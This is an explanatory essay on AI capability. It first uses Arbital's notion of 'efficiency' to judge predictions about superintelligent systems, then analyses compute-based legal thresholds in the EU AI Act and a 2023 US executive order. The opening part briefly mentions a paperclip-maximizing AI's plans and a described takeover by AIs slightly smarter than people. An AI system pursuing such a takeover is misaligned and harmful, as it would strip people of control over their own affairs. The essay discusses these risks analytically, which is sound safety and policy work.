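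The concept of efficiency helps test predictions about very capable AI. Suppose someone claims that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would follow a certain plan, but you can easily think of a plan that would make more. The claim is probably wrong, because a very capable AI shouldn't miss a plan that a person can find in five minutes.

Arbital also uses the concept of efficiency to argue that corporations aren't superintelligences. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake.

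An agent can be efficient in this sense and still waste a lot of computation. A program that checks every possible continuation of a tic-tac-toe game never makes a mistake, though a short list of rules would play just as well. The waste would count as a mistake only if saving computation were one of the program's goals.

If an agent were efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain, nobody could think of an equivalent of the poisoned meat that it had overlooked. But an agent could be dangerous without being that capable. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a system can be smarter than people in some ways and not others, and that the safety problem doesn't change much when the last human advantage disappears. In reply, someone concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than necessary, but defends it as a quick answer to people who expect a superintelligence to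 overlook the obvious.

The commenter's objection holds up well. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a takeover by AIs that start out only slightly smarter than people. The assumption also fits current models badly. They combine superhuman abilities with errors that people can sometimes predict, so if one does something that looks foolish, it may well be foolish.

### Training computation as a legal threshold

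Several lawmakers have chosen to use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models deserve special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks.

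A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This puts it just over the threshold. Training on half as much text would put it well under.

The threshold is based on how much computation a developer uses, so it doesn't account for how efficiently they use it. The law presumes that a mediocre model is highly capable if an inefficient method took 2 × 10^25 operations to produce it, but the presumption doesn't apply to a stronger model that a better method produced with 5 × 10^24.

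It also leaves out what happens after training. Without any extra training, the o3 preview solved more puzzles when it made more attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. Running 30,000 copies of a model also takes no more training computation than running one.

Another gap is that the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, not narrow ones. A 2023 US executive order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23 for models trained mostly on biological sequences. The lower threshold covered narrow models that might be dangerous with a thousandth of the computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

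Computation still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and an auditor can check it against records of chips and electricity. Capability tests are easier to get wrong, because a model may do far better once someone finds the right harness. Larger training runs also tend to produce more capable models when developers use similar methods. So the threshold is a reasonable and easy way to choose which models to examine closely, as long as regulators don't treat models below it as safe. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as test results or number of users.

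A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimated, a result that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to that level to keep covering models with the same abilities, and the rule would then apply to more developers. If they wanted to cover only the largest training runs, they would have to raise it instead. Computation for those runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate the threshold would rise to about 1.3 × 10^26 over the same two years. The Commission can change the number, but it must first decide whether the rule is meant for models that can do dangerous things or for the developers that spend the most.
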